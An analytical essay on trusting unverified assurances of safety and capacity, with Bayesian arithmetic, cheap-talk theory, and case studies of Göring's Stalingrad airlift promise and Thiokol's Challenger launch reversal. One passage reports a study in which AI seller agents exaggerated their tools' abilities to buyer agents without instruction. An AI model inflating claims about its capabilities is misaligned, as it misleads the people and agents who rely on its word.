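# Relying on unverified assurances of safety and capacity in high-stakes decisions

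## What an assurance tells its receiver

An assurance is a statement by one party, the giver, that something is safe or can be done, made to another party, the receiver, who will act on it. Commanders, regulators, hospital managers and software buyers all depend on assurances, because nobody in charge of anything large can inspect every part of it. Many well-known disasters happened after a person in authority asked whether something would work, was told yes and went ahead, while someone who knew the machinery better thought it would not.

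Engineers use the word "assurance" more strictly than most people do. NIST, the American standards agency, defines it as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. In everyday speech, a statement can be an assurance without any grounds for it. A receiver who assumes that an everyday assurance meets the engineers' definition has already made a mistake.

Verification means checking an assurance against evidence that its giver does not control. A supplier's own test report does not meet this condition, however carefully the buyer reads it, because it is still the supplier's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, defines verification a little more loosely, as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. The claim must also be definite enough to test. *Toward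 Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) calls a claim verifiable if it is falsifiable and if evidence and arguments can bear on how likely it is to be true. Its examples of what AI developers promise range from following stated rules on data use, which an inspector could test, to acting in society's interests, which is much harder to define precisely.

Assurances come in two kinds. A capacity assurance concerns performance: a removal firm tells a family that its van will take everything in the flat in one trip. A safety assurance concerns harm: a mechanic tells a driver that the brakes will hold on a mountain road. By evening the family knows whether the firm was right. The driver who gets home has learned much less, since worn brakes hold on most descents. (The two kinds can run together. If people will die unless supplies arrive, a promise of deliveries is a safety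 matter too.)

### Why the receiver cannot simply look

The receiver of an assurance often would not understand the evidence for it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a doctor who could explain a contribution to the study of ulcers only by giving the patient something like four years of medical school. The doctor may be tempted to claim instead to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. That claim takes no effort to make, and the patient cannot easily verify it, partly because "best" has no definite meaning. Receivers who lack the expertise to judge an assurance will find a specialist's objection to it equally hard to judge.

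Other receivers could understand the evidence but never get to see it. According to the 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments of AI systems rely on public information and public products. When a company gives assessors more access, it usually does so under a one-off contract, and it can influence the timing, the scope and what the assessor publishes. Some of the secrecy is legitimate, since details about weapons risks could help people who want to cause harm. But *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, cites an argument by Charnock and colleagues that restricted access makes outside evaluators more likely to miss real problems.

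The receiver may also have to decide before a check can be finished. The 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues lists the speed of AI development among the reasons why claims about it are hard to verify, since it leaves people less time to state the claims carefully, defend them and evaluate them. Even an audit finding that was accurate when it was made may mislead within days or weeks, because the company keeps changing the AI system.

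The last obstacle is that the feared event may be rare, which is a problem even for an expert with full access and plenty of time. A part that fails once in a thousand uses will probably get through a hundred trials. The person giving the assurance has the same problem. The mechanic may sincerely believe the brakes are safe, with no better grounds than that nobody has come back to complain.

### What a yes is worth

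Suppose that before anyone speaks the receiver thinks the claim is true with probability p. The giver says yes with probability a if the claim is true, and with probability b if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the receiver's belief after a yes:

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The numerator is the chance that the claim is true and the giver says yes. The denominator is the chance that the giver says yes, whether or not the claim is true.

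Suppose the receiver's initial belief is p = 0.7 and the giver always says yes when the claim is true (a = 1). If the giver would also say yes nine times in ten when the claim is false (b = 0.9), a yes raises the receiver's belief only to 0.7 / 0.97, or 0.72, so the receiver has learned very little from a clear answer. If the giver would say yes to a false claim only one time in ten (b = 0.1), the same yes raises belief to 0.7 / 0.73, or 0.96.

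How far an assurance moves belief depends on the ratio of a to b. A cautious engineer who confirms only half of the true claims and one in twenty of the false ones moves belief to the same 0.96. A yes raises belief in a claim only if a no would have been more likely had the claim been false. When a and b are equal, a yes is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so it leaves every prior belief unchanged. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls such a signal neutral.

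The receiver can look at how often a giver says no. With p = 0.7 and a = 1, a giver with b = 0.1 says no 27 times in a hundred, and a giver with b = 0.9 says no 3 times. Someone who has never brought bad news may have had a run of good projects, but the receiver should at least consider that b may be high. Asking more people helps less than the receiver might hope. Three yeses from givers with b = 0.9 raise belief from 0.7 to only 0.76, even if each giver formed an opinion independently. If the second and third are repeating what the first said, they add nothing.

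A high b does not require a liar. Optimism will produce one, and so will ignorance, or a boss who reacts badly to the word no. (The arithmetic for warnings is the same, with yes and no changing places.)

### When a check pays for itself

A perfect check always reveals whether the claim is true. For a receiver who would otherwise go ahead, it is worth buying when it costs less than the remaining probability that the claim is false multiplied by the avoidable loss. The avoidable loss is what the receiver would lose by acting on a false assurance, minus what they would lose by holding back.

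Say that loss is $1 million, and keep p = 0.7 and a = 1:

| Chance of a yes if the claim is false (b) | Belief after a yes | Remaining doubt | Most a perfect check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | $300,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.28 | $278,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.18 | $176,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.04 | $41,000 |

A check that costs $100,000 is worth buying after a yes from the giver with b = 0.9, but not after a yes from the giver with b = 0.1. If the loss rises to $10 million, the check is worth buying in both cases. High stakes can therefore justify a check even when trust is high. With a 1% chance that the assurance is false and an avoidable loss of $1 billion, a perfect check is worth up to $10 million.

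Real checks are imperfect, and one that catches half of the false assurances without rejecting any true ones is worth half as much as a perfect one. Delay also reduces a check's value, and a result that arrives after the decision is worth nothing to that decision. If the receiver already doubts the claim enough to refuse, the check is instead worth the probability that the claim is true multiplied by the benefit that would be lost by refusing.

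### Cheap talk and verifiable disclosure

How readily someone gives a false assurance depends a good deal on what they want. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that cost nothing to send and that the receiver cannot verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model, in which a better-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing its behaviour alone, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in. The closer their interests are, the more the report can convey.

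*Signaling Games* (2007), a survey of this literature, mentions spending on a public project as a typical application. Suppose the right budget is equally likely to be any figure from $0 to $100 million. The department that will spend the money always wants $10 million more than the right figure, and each side's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the gap between the actual budget and the one it wants. The department can then send at most two credible messages, "below $30 million" and "above $30 million". The finance ministry responds by granting the middle of the reported range, $15 million or $65 million. A department whose true need is exactly $30 million would like $40 million, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to misreport. Any finer scale would fail because the department would exaggerate. If it wants $25 million or more above the right figure, no message is credible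 at all.

Talk also conveys nothing when every sender wants the same response whatever the truth is. In the survey's job-market example, if words alone set wages, every applicant picks the words that bring the highest wage, so all of them get the same wage. In the notation above, a equals b. A supplier who wants the contract whether or not the product works is in the same position. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* lecture notes describe the other extreme, where the parties have identical interests. They can reach an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything, but they can also get stuck in one where the receiver ignores all messages and the sender therefore has no reason to make them informative.

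The result is different when the giver can prove what they say. Grossman and Milgrom both study sellers who can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Grossman's example is a box of zero to a hundred apples, sold by someone who knows the number. If the seller labels it "at least six", the buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller leaves it unlabelled, the buyer should assume that it is empty. Every seller with something to show therefore shows it, and buyers can treat silence as evidence. In Milgrom's model, the buyer likewise assumes the worst about anything the salesman leaves out, so the salesman does best to disclose everything that matters.

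Someone who receives an assurance can therefore ask for the demonstration and count a refusal against the claim. But the argument requires strong conditions. The buyer must be able to tell when the salesman is withholding something, which amounts to verifying the statement "I have reported everything I know". When Milgrom assumes that the buyer can take in only a few of the available facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose own tests are sometimes inconclusive. That seller can stay silent about a bad result and be mistaken for one who has no clear result.

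People are also less suspicious than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple version of the game with human subjects. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about the silence unless they got repeated feedback. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) describes how AI suppliers can similarly emphasise favourable benchmark scores and say less about limitations and safety risks.

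A further problem is that many safety assurances claim a system cannot do something dangerous, and a demonstration can refute such a claim but can hardly establish it. The survey of signaling games points out that a pianist can prove a level of skill by playing, but cannot prove the lack of greater skill, since the listener may suspect a deliberately bad performance.

Where the seller cannot show quality directly, Grossman suggests a guarantee. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built, but anyone can see whether it breaks down, and a seller who refuses to cover breakdowns signals that the car may be poorly built. A guarantee works if the failure it covers happens often enough to punish bad sellers and if money can make up for the harm. A rare catastrophe meets neither condition. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats talk that carries no penalty for lying and hard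 proof as two ends of a continuum, and most real assurances fall somewhere between them.

### Why taking someone's word is often right

Relying on an unchecked assurance can still be reasonable. For most decisions in daily life, the calculation in the table favors not checking, because either the doubt or the potential loss is small, and a second mechanic costs money. Refusing every unverified claim would also have serious drawbacks. Brundage and colleagues' 2020 report warns against both blind trust in AI and blind rejection of it, and asks for confidence in proportion to the evidence.

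The receiver also has reasons to expect a fair answer. A pilot who declares the aircraft fit to fly will be on board and so shares the risk. A firm with a name to protect loses future business when its promises fail, and *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) notes that economists have long seen reputations and brand names as a substitute for an outside enforcer. Like a guarantee, though, reputation works only if somebody discovers the failure. Sometimes other people have already checked the claim. According to the 2020 report, passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the norms, laws and institutions around it, not because of its publicity, although the report adds that recent crashes showed that even this arrangement needs constant vigilance.

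Some givers are honest. *Signaling Games* cites experiments in which some people were reluctant to lie even when lying paid. *Toolflation* (2026) found something similar among AI agents that sell software tools to other AI agents. Every seller model exaggerated to some degree without being told to, but in sixteen of twenty markets the exaggeration stayed mild, although inflated claims could pay. This is only limited comfort, because the incentives, instructions and information were the same in all twenty markets, and the buyers' only protection was the sellers' restraint, which they could not check either.

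A bad outcome after an unverified assurance does not by itself show that the receiver was at fault, since relying on the assurance may have been a reasonable bet. The receiver is at fault only if something more specific, which they could have known at the time, made the assurance a poor basis for the decision. For example, the giver may have had every reason to say yes whether or not it was true. Or thousands of lives may have depended on a claim that an afternoon's calculation would have shown to be false, or someone may have already done that calculation and been ignored.

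## The Stalingrad airlift, 1942

In November 1942 Soviet forces surrounded the German Sixth Army, about 250,000 men, at Stalingrad. Adolf Hitler ordered the army to stay where it was and told the Luftwaffe, the German air force, to supply it by air. The planes brought in well under half of what the army needed to survive, and the last of its men surrendered on 2 February 1943.

The usual explanation for the airlift is that Hermann Göring, the Luftwaffe's commander in chief, wrongly promised that his planes could supply the trapped army, and Hitler believed him. Hayward (1997), in *Stalingrad*, consulted the diaries of the air commanders at the front and found that the first assurance came from Göring's chief of staff, who withdrew it within days. By then several specialists had objected, and a few lines of arithmetic would have shown that the promise was hopeless.

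### From 20 to 24 November

The Soviet offensive began on 19 November, while Hitler was on holiday in the Bavarian Alps. By the next day Soviet troops had broken through on both sides of Stalingrad. Hitler told Field Marshal Erich von Manstein to take over a new army group there and sent for Hans Jeschonnek, chief of the Luftwaffe's general staff, to discuss what aircraft could contribute. Göring was busy with a conference on oil.

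Nobody made a verbatim record of the meeting between Hitler and Jeschonnek. As Hayward reconstructs it, partly from postwar statements by Jeschonnek's staff, Hitler said that the enemy would probably cut the army off but that Manstein would soon free it. Jeschonnek assured him that the Luftwaffe could fly in enough supplies if it used bombers as well as transport planes and kept adequate airfields inside and outside the pocket. It had, after all, supplied 100,000 men at Demyansk for several months the previous winter. Jeschonnek had made no detailed calculations and had not consulted the commanders who would have to carry out the airlift.

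The answer suited Hitler, who had told the German public in September that nobody would drive the Germans from Stalingrad. On 21 November he ordered Friedrich Paulus, the Sixth Army's commander, to stand firm, and said that orders about an airlift would follow. He also seems to have telephoned Göring that day. Göring had no figures in front of him either, and promised only that the Luftwaffe would do everything in its power. When they met on 22 November, Hitler asked whether he still supported the idea. Göring said yes, without qualification, and then left for Paris.

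Hitler travelled to his headquarters in East Prussia on 23 November, and early on the 24th he radioed Paulus that the army would stay and that a hundred more Junkers transports were on their way. According to Kurt Zeitzler, chief of the army's general staff, Hitler was by now talking of holding out all winter and sending relief in the spring. Jeschonnek had given his assurance for a short gap, but Hitler was relying on it for a siege that might last months.

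### Why Demyansk was a poor guide

Jeschonnek's main evidence was the Demyansk airlift. It is sensible to check an assurance against the outcomes of comparable cases (a "reference class" in forecasting), but Demyansk was not very comparable to Stalingrad.

Soviet forces had trapped the 100,000 men at Demyansk, in north-western Russia, in February 1942, and they needed 300 tons of supplies a day. *The Ghosts of Stalingrad* (Akins, 2004) draws on an account by Fritz Morzik, the colonel in charge of the air transport. Morzik wanted at least 150 planes fit to fly, but the cold kept most aircraft on the ground, so the Luftwaffe had to commit almost 500. By his count, they delivered 302 tons a day over three months. *On the Brink*, a chapter on the Luftwaffe's campaigns of 1942, gives a lower average of 265 tons and reports the loss of 265 transports, or 30 per cent of the transport force.

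At the Demyansk rate of supply per man, 250,000 men would need 750 tons a day. The Sixth Army's officers first asked for that amount but cut it to 500 tons within days. At Demyansk's ratio of planes to tons, delivering 750 tons would have taken 1,250 aircraft. The Luftwaffe had about 750 of its standard transport, the Junkers 52 (Ju 52), according to Osprey Publishing's *The Luftwaffe's Stalingrad Airlift*, and a third of those were supporting the fighting in Tunisia.

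The Soviets also opposed the Stalingrad airlift more strongly than the one at Demyansk. Morzik noted that the Soviet air force never attacked the bases from which the Demyansk flights took off, and thought that one short, concentrated attack on them would have stopped the airlift. Around Stalingrad the Soviets had 1,267 aircraft when their offensive began, although up to a quarter were defective, according to *The Stalingrad airlift statistics*. Osprey Publishing's *Stalingrad* describes the air blockade that followed, with radar-directed fighters, a ring of anti-aircraft guns and repeated raids on the German airfields. Jeschonnek could not have foreseen all of this on 20 November. But the size of the trapped army was enough to make Demyansk a poor comparison, and Hayward thinks Jeschonnek probably realised this once he had time to think.

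The Demyansk airlift had also come closer to failing than its reputation suggested. The front had settled near the pocket, which kept the flights short. Even so, at one stage fewer than a quarter of the aircraft were fit to fly, and the Luftwaffe found enough planes and crews only by stripping them from its flying schools. Morzik later wrote that the success had made people far too optimistic about what air transport could do.

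### Where the warnings stopped

Three Luftwaffe generals at the front said from the start that the airlift could not work, but none of them got to speak to Hitler before he decided.

Martin Fiebig commanded the air corps responsible for the Stalingrad sector. On 21 November he telephoned Arthur Schmidt, the Sixth Army's chief of staff, and asked how the army expected to survive once the enemy had cut its supply line. Schmidt replied that it would be supplied by air. Fiebig told him this was impossible, especially with so many transport aircraft already busy in North Africa. Paulus listened to the call on another line. Fiebig called Schmidt again at seven the next morning to repeat the warning.

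Wolfgang Pickert, who commanded the anti-aircraft division in the pocket, gave Paulus and Schmidt the same message in person on 22 November and urged them to break out. Schmidt objected that Hitler had ordered the army to stay, that it was short of fuel, and that a breakout would mean abandoning 15,000 sick and wounded. He concluded that the airlift simply had to be done. His reasons showed why the army needed the airlift to succeed, but not whether the planes for it existed.

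At first, Fiebig's and Pickert's warnings went no further than Paulus's army. That evening Paulus told his superiors that he intended to hold his ground, provided he could close his southern front and receive ample supplies by air. He asked for freedom to act, but only if he could not build defences in the south. On the 23rd he asked again, reporting that adequate supply was impossible and that the army must break out. Hitler replied with his order of the 24th.

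Wolfram von Richthofen commanded the air fleet in southern Russia, and Hitler liked and admired him. On 21 November he telephoned Göring, Jeschonnek, Zeitzler and Maximilian von Weichs, the army group commander above Paulus, and told them he lacked the aircraft to supply Paulus's army. Nobody would put him through to Hitler, but he persuaded Weichs and Zeitzler. Weichs informed the High Command on the 22nd that even in good weather the available planes could carry only a tenth of the army's daily needs, and Zeitzler took the argument to Hitler.

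Hitler heard the specialists' case second-hand from Zeitzler, whom he thought too anxious, and told him to stop listening to defeatists. The two senior officers travelling with Hitler, Wilhelm Keitel and Alfred Jodl, both advised holding on, but neither had the staff with him to work out what the Luftwaffe could carry.

On 25 November Walther von Seydlitz, a corps commander in the pocket, wrote a long report arguing that the army must break out or perish. He correctly pointed out that only 30 Ju 52s were at hand, but he weakened his warning by claiming that even 1,000 tons a day would not be enough, when the army's own quartermaster had just reported that it could survive on 500.

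### Jeschonnek's retraction and the supply containers

Jeschonnek regretted his assurance almost at once. He had his staff check the figures, talked to Richthofen several times and concluded that the Luftwaffe could not come close to supplying the army, even in good weather. Either before Hitler left Bavaria or during the journey north, Jeschonnek suggested to him that the Sixth Army should break out after all. He made the suggestion meekly, reluctant to bring bad news. Psychologists have since studied this reluctance in other settings. Hitler replied that Göring had now given his personal word.

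Göring's assurance in effect cancelled Jeschonnek's withdrawal of his earlier one, although the two were not independent. Göring had consulted no transport experts himself, and he later said that he had relied on Jeschonnek's figures. Once Jeschonnek had withdrawn his assurance, very little supported either one.

Jeschonnek had based his calculations on standard air-supply containers known as the "250 kg" and the "1,000 kg", but his supply officer told him that they held only about two-thirds of those weights. The containers were named after the bombs they replaced on an aircraft's racks. A plan for 300 tons based on the nominal weights would deliver only about 200, so delivering the full 300 would take 50 percent more flights.

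Jeschonnek told Göring immediately and asked him to warn Hitler. Göring said it was too late and forbade Jeschonnek to tell Hitler himself. He then telephoned Hitler, repeated his promise without conditions and invited him to ring Erhard Milch, the Luftwaffe's second-in-command, if he had any doubts. This is the most damaging episode in the affair, but the evidence for it is thin. Hayward takes it from Milch's diary for May 1946, when Milch had just heard the story and was furious with Göring.

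### The sums

Zeitzler's staff worked out what the airlift would have to deliver. If the army ran down its stocks and took every emergency measure, it could survive on an average of 300 tons a day. Bad weather would keep the planes on the ground on many days, so each flying day would have to bring in about 500 tons. (That amounts to flying on three days in five.)

A Ju 52 carried about two tons, so delivering 500 tons a day took about 250 loads. Loading and unloading were slow, and a plane could make one trip a day or perhaps two. At one trip each, that required about 250 planes fit to fly. Only 30 to 40 per cent of the transports in Richthofen's fleet were fit to fly at any one time, so the Luftwaffe needed a total of between 625 planes (250 / 0.4) and about 830 (250 / 0.3). Hayward (1998), in *The Stalingrad Airlift*, puts the requirement at 800 or more.

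The same steps can be applied to the larger amounts that the Sixth Army asked for:

| Average needed per day | Needed per flying day | Ju 52 loads | Planes needed if 40% can fly | Planes needed if 30% can fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tons (bare survival) | 500 tons | 250 | 625 | 830 |
| 500 tons (reduced request) | 830 tons | 420 | 1,040 | 1,390 |
| 750 tons (first request) | 1,250 tons | 625 | 1,560 | 2,080 |

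Even the top row of the table required roughly every Ju 52 in the Luftwaffe. This was foreseeable at the time. On 9 November, before the offensive began, only 12 of the 41 Ju 52s in one of Richthofen's transport units could fly, and only 13 of the 35 in another. On 25 November he could spare only 30 of his 295 transports for the Sixth Army, since the rest were out of action or supplying other units, and those 30 delivered 75 tons that day.

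The Luftwaffe then closed specialist training schools, took over airliners and courier planes, and by Akins's figures gathered about 350 transports and 190 Heinkel 111 bombers. If every transport carried two tons and every bomber carried Osprey Publishing's figure of 1.1 tons, the whole fleet could have lifted about 910 tons at once. With 30 to 40 per cent of the aircraft fit to fly, and flights on three days in five, the average would have been about 160 to 220 tons a day.

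The airlift actually delivered an average of about 117 tons a day. Crews flew in 362 tons on the best day, 7 December, but reached 300 only a few times. Osprey Publishing counts 6,098 flights that set out over 71 days, or 86 a day, so the assumption of one trip per working plane was, if anything, generous. About a quarter of those flights delivered nothing. The Luftwaffe lost 488 aircraft and more than 1,000 airmen.

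German officers afterwards blamed the weather, the shortage of transports and the size of the army. Osprey Publishing argues that they played down the Soviet air force, which did as much as any other factor to defeat the airlift. The dispute is over why the average was 117 tons rather than, say, 190. It makes little difference to the judgement on Göring's promise, because on these figures the fleet fell well short of 300 tons even before Soviet pilots had shot anything down.

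Jeschonnek's condition about airfields was not met either. Göring forbade the Ju 52s at Tatsinskaya, one of the two main supply bases, to leave until they came under direct fire. Soviet tanks arrived on 24 December, and the Luftwaffe lost nearly a third of the operational aircraft there during the escape. The surviving aircraft had to fly from bases much farther away. Soviet troops took Pitomnik, the only airfield in the pocket that could handle large-scale traffic, on 16 January, and Gumrak, a poor substitute, on 22 January. After that, crews could do little more than drop supplies for starving troops to search for in the snow.

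### Testing the familiar story

The best-known scene of the airlift is a quarrel between Zeitzler and Göring in front of Hitler. *A dramatic decision*, an extract from Zeitzler's memoirs, places it on the night of 23 to 24 November, just before the final order to Paulus. Zeitzler asks Göring whether he knows what tonnage the army needs each day. Göring does not, but says his staff will. Zeitzler gives the figures, 300 tons on average and 500 on each flying day. Göring says he can do it, Zeitzler calls this a lie, and Hitler decides he has no choice but to believe Göring.

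Hayward accepts that the quarrel took place but moves its date to about 27 November, three days after the order. Göring had left for Paris on the 22nd and spent the next four days visiting art dealers and galleries. Richthofen complained about the trip in his diary on the 25th. Zeitzler could only date the quarrel to between 22 and 26 November.

For Göring's movements, Hayward relies on David Irving, who was later found by a British court to have distorted evidence about Hitler. Plaut (1945), in *Activity of the Einsatzstab Reichsleiter Rosenberg in France*, a report for American intelligence, provides some independent support. It lists Göring's known visits to the Jeu de Paume, the Paris museum where German officials displayed confiscated art for him to choose from, including visits on 24 and 27 November 1942. Göring can hardly have quarrelled with Zeitzler in East Prussia in the small hours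 of the 24th and been in Paris later that day. The visit on the 27th makes Hayward's own timing rather tight, and the quarrel may have come a day or so later than he thinks. By then the airlift had begun. Hitler could still have changed his mind, but he was defending a decision he had already announced.

Several other parts of the familiar story come from people who had reason to hide their own role. Manstein blamed Göring in his memoirs, but on 24 November 1942 he had sent the High Command his own assessment. It described a breakout as the safest course but said the army might still be saved if a relief operation could start in early December and the airlift met the army's needs. Hitler presented the assessment as proof that he had been right.

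Göring claimed that he could not have refused. He told a friend, Bruno Lörzer, that Hitler had warned him that the army was lost if the Luftwaffe could not do it, so refusing would have left him with the blame. He told an official, Paul Körner, that Hitler already had Jeschonnek's figures, so there was nothing left to object to. Both stories come from interviews with Lörzer and Körner in 1955 and 1956, more than a decade later, and Göring had reason to excuse himself. Zeitzler contradicted Hitler repeatedly that week and kept his post. Disagreement was still risky, and Jodl had become cautious after the rough treatment he received for siding with another general against Hitler in September.

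If the excuse is true, Göring would have said yes whatever the state of his air force, so Hitler could learn nothing about its capacity from his answer. Hitler had some reason to suspect this at the time. Göring had a poor record of keeping promises, had left the daily running of the Luftwaffe to others for a year, and had answered without presenting any analysis of his own.

It is harder to say whether Göring believed his own promise. Hermann Plocher, in a study for the US Air Force, thought he might have. Hayward is sure he did not, but his main evidence is the remark to Lörzer and the story about the containers, both late and second-hand. There is much better evidence that Göring failed to consult his transport experts than that he lied.

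Hayward divides responsibility for the decision among three men. He blames Jeschonnek for answering before studying the question, but credits him with admitting this. He holds Göring and Hitler equally responsible, and more so than Jeschonnek. Göring made a promise without examining it and then suppressed the correction, while Hitler accepted both assurances without question because they fitted what he already wanted to do.

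It is unclear how much the assurances mattered. Richthofen wrote in his diary on 25 November that Hitler had heard all his generals' arguments and rejected them, because he believed that the army could hold on and that German forces would never reach Stalingrad again if they left. The second reason did not depend on the airlift. If Göring had said honestly that the Luftwaffe could not supply the army, Hitler might have changed the order, or he might have found another reason to stay.

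In January 1943, with his men eating the last of their horses, Paulus demanded to know who had said that the Luftwaffe could supply him. He told a visiting air force officer that he would have broken out if anyone had told him it was impossible. By Fiebig's and Pickert's accounts, both of them had told him so in November. Fiebig wrote his account a week after this outburst, when he had good reason to put his warnings on record, and Pickert's is the only surviving account of his meeting. But Richthofen's diary supports them. On 21 November, before there was a failure to explain, he wrote that the Sixth Army was counting on his planes and that he was making every effort to convince it that they could not supply it.

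## The Challenger launch decision, 1986

On the morning of 28 January 1986, after a night of frost, NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger from Florida. It broke up 73 seconds later, and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the two booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch because they feared the booster joints would not seal in the cold. Their managers then overruled them and sent NASA a signed recommendation to go ahead.

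Thiokol first opposed the launch but approved it after its customer, NASA, objected, unlike Jeschonnek, who tried to take back an assurance he had already given at Stalingrad. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) gives the fullest account of Thiokol's reversal. The commission, led by former secretary of state William Rogers, questioned the main participants.

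### How the joint worked

Each booster was a steel tube packed with solid fuel. Crews at the launch site assembled it from four segments, so it had three "field joints". At each joint, the bottom rim of the upper segment slotted into a U-shaped channel on the segment below. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the joint one behind the other, and a layer of putty shielded them from the hot gas.

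At ignition, the gas pushed on the putty, which squeezed the air behind it and forced the first ring into the gap it had to close. The ring had to move quickly because the rising pressure also bent the metal and widened the gap, which was fully open after about six-tenths of a second. Warm rubber springs back much faster than cold rubber. Thiokol tested this in 1985 by squeezing a ring between metal plates and then drawing the plates apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. In a real joint the gas pressure helps to push the ring into place, so a flight at 50°F would not necessarily leak. The Rogers Commission later estimated the temperature of the joint that failed on Challenger at about 28°F.

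The second ring was a backup, but the widening gap could loosen it too. In December 1982 NASA stopped classifying the joint as having a backup, and recorded that a leak past the first ring could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. Managers at NASA and Thiokol still assumed the second ring would work in all but the worst cases.

### The evening of 27 January

NASA called off a launch on the 27th because of high winds and rescheduled it for 9.38 the next morning, when forecasters expected about 26°F. Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard about the cold at around 2.30 p.m. Florida time, which gave them six hours to prepare for the main conference call. Some of their charts were still arriving by fax when the call began.

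The call linked Utah with the Kennedy Space Center in Florida and the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters for NASA. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, explained that cold would make the rings slower to seal. His main evidence was the coldest launch so far, in January 1985, when the joints were at 53°F and jet-black soot had blown past the first ring. Someone asked him to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't. When someone else pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F, Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had leaked far more.

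Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then gave the company's advice not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster project manager, asked Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, what he recommended. Kilminster sided with his engineers.

Mulloy did not accept their reasoning. He argued that NASA had no temperature limit for the joint and that Thiokol was proposing to create one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. He said a 53°F limit might keep NASA from launching until April. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" at the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice, so Thiokol could have stopped the launch by repeating its answer.

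Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, and the break lasted thirty. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint on a pad for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them his photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw they were not persuading the managers. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer ever spoke in favour of launching. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers settled the question among themselves.

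At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anybody disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing. He and the others at NASA had heard none of the argument in Utah, because Thiokol had muted its line.

In the fax that followed, Thiokol conceded that colder rings would be harder and take longer to seat, but called the temperature data inconclusive. The managers had agreed on two grounds for confidence. One was that the first ring could survive three times the worst erosion so far, although Mulloy later put the margin at two and a half. That margin came from tests at ordinary temperatures on rings with pieces cut out, which had little bearing on whether a stiff ring would move in time. The other was that the second ring would seal if the first did not, but NASA had officially stopped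 relying on that three years earlier. Mulloy had two tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, but they used a test rig rather than a real joint.

### How the burden of proof turned

In a normal readiness review, the contractor had to show that its hardware was fit to fly, so missing data counted against launching. On 27 January the burden of proof was reversed, and missing data counted in favour of launching. Lund told the Commission that he had always had to defend Thiokol's readiness to Marshall, but this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He said it took him several days to see that the roles had switched.

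The engineers could not have met that standard even with much better data. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of Challenger's six field joints had not failed, so a proof that all six would fail would have been wrong. At most, the engineers could have shown that failure had become more likely. That should have been enough to delay the launch. On a first call at 5.45 p.m., Thiokol's opinion had been that NASA should wait until noon or the afternoon, and even a 1 per cent chance of losing the shuttle and its crew would have justified a wait of a day or two. But Mulloy was weighing more than a short delay, because a 53°F rule would have applied to every later winter launch as well.

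Hardy testified that the questioning was no tougher than in many other reviews, and Mulloy denied having told Thiokol to reconsider. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, testified that the company "was directed to reassess" its data. The NASA managers had a point about the 53°F figure. Thiokol had chosen it because it was the lowest temperature the shuttle had flown at, and nothing in particular happens to the rubber at that temperature.

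McDonald could see why NASA's managers objected to a 53°F minimum, but not why they would accept anything below 40°F, which he understood to be the bottom of the motor's qualified range. Mulloy answered that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was at 55°F. McDonald called this asinine, since several hours at 100 below zero would cool that much fuel by only a few degrees. Mulloy's reading of the limit gave the O-rings almost no protection against a cold night.

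Much the same happened the next morning over ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, the company that built the orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure that it was safe to fly. NASA's director of shuttle engineering did not take this as a "no-go". The Commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous, but it also criticised NASA for appearing to want proof of danger. (The ice did not cause the accident.)

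### What the launch officials never heard

Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme from Houston, and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters, were above Reinartz in the decision chain. Reinartz's deputy, Judson Lovingood, had advised him to alert Aldrich, but Reinartz decided against it. At about 11.30 p.m. he and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich to say that rough seas might keep ships from recovering the boosters, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy later explained that Thiokol's concern had not involved breaking any launch rule and that his own level of management had resolved it.

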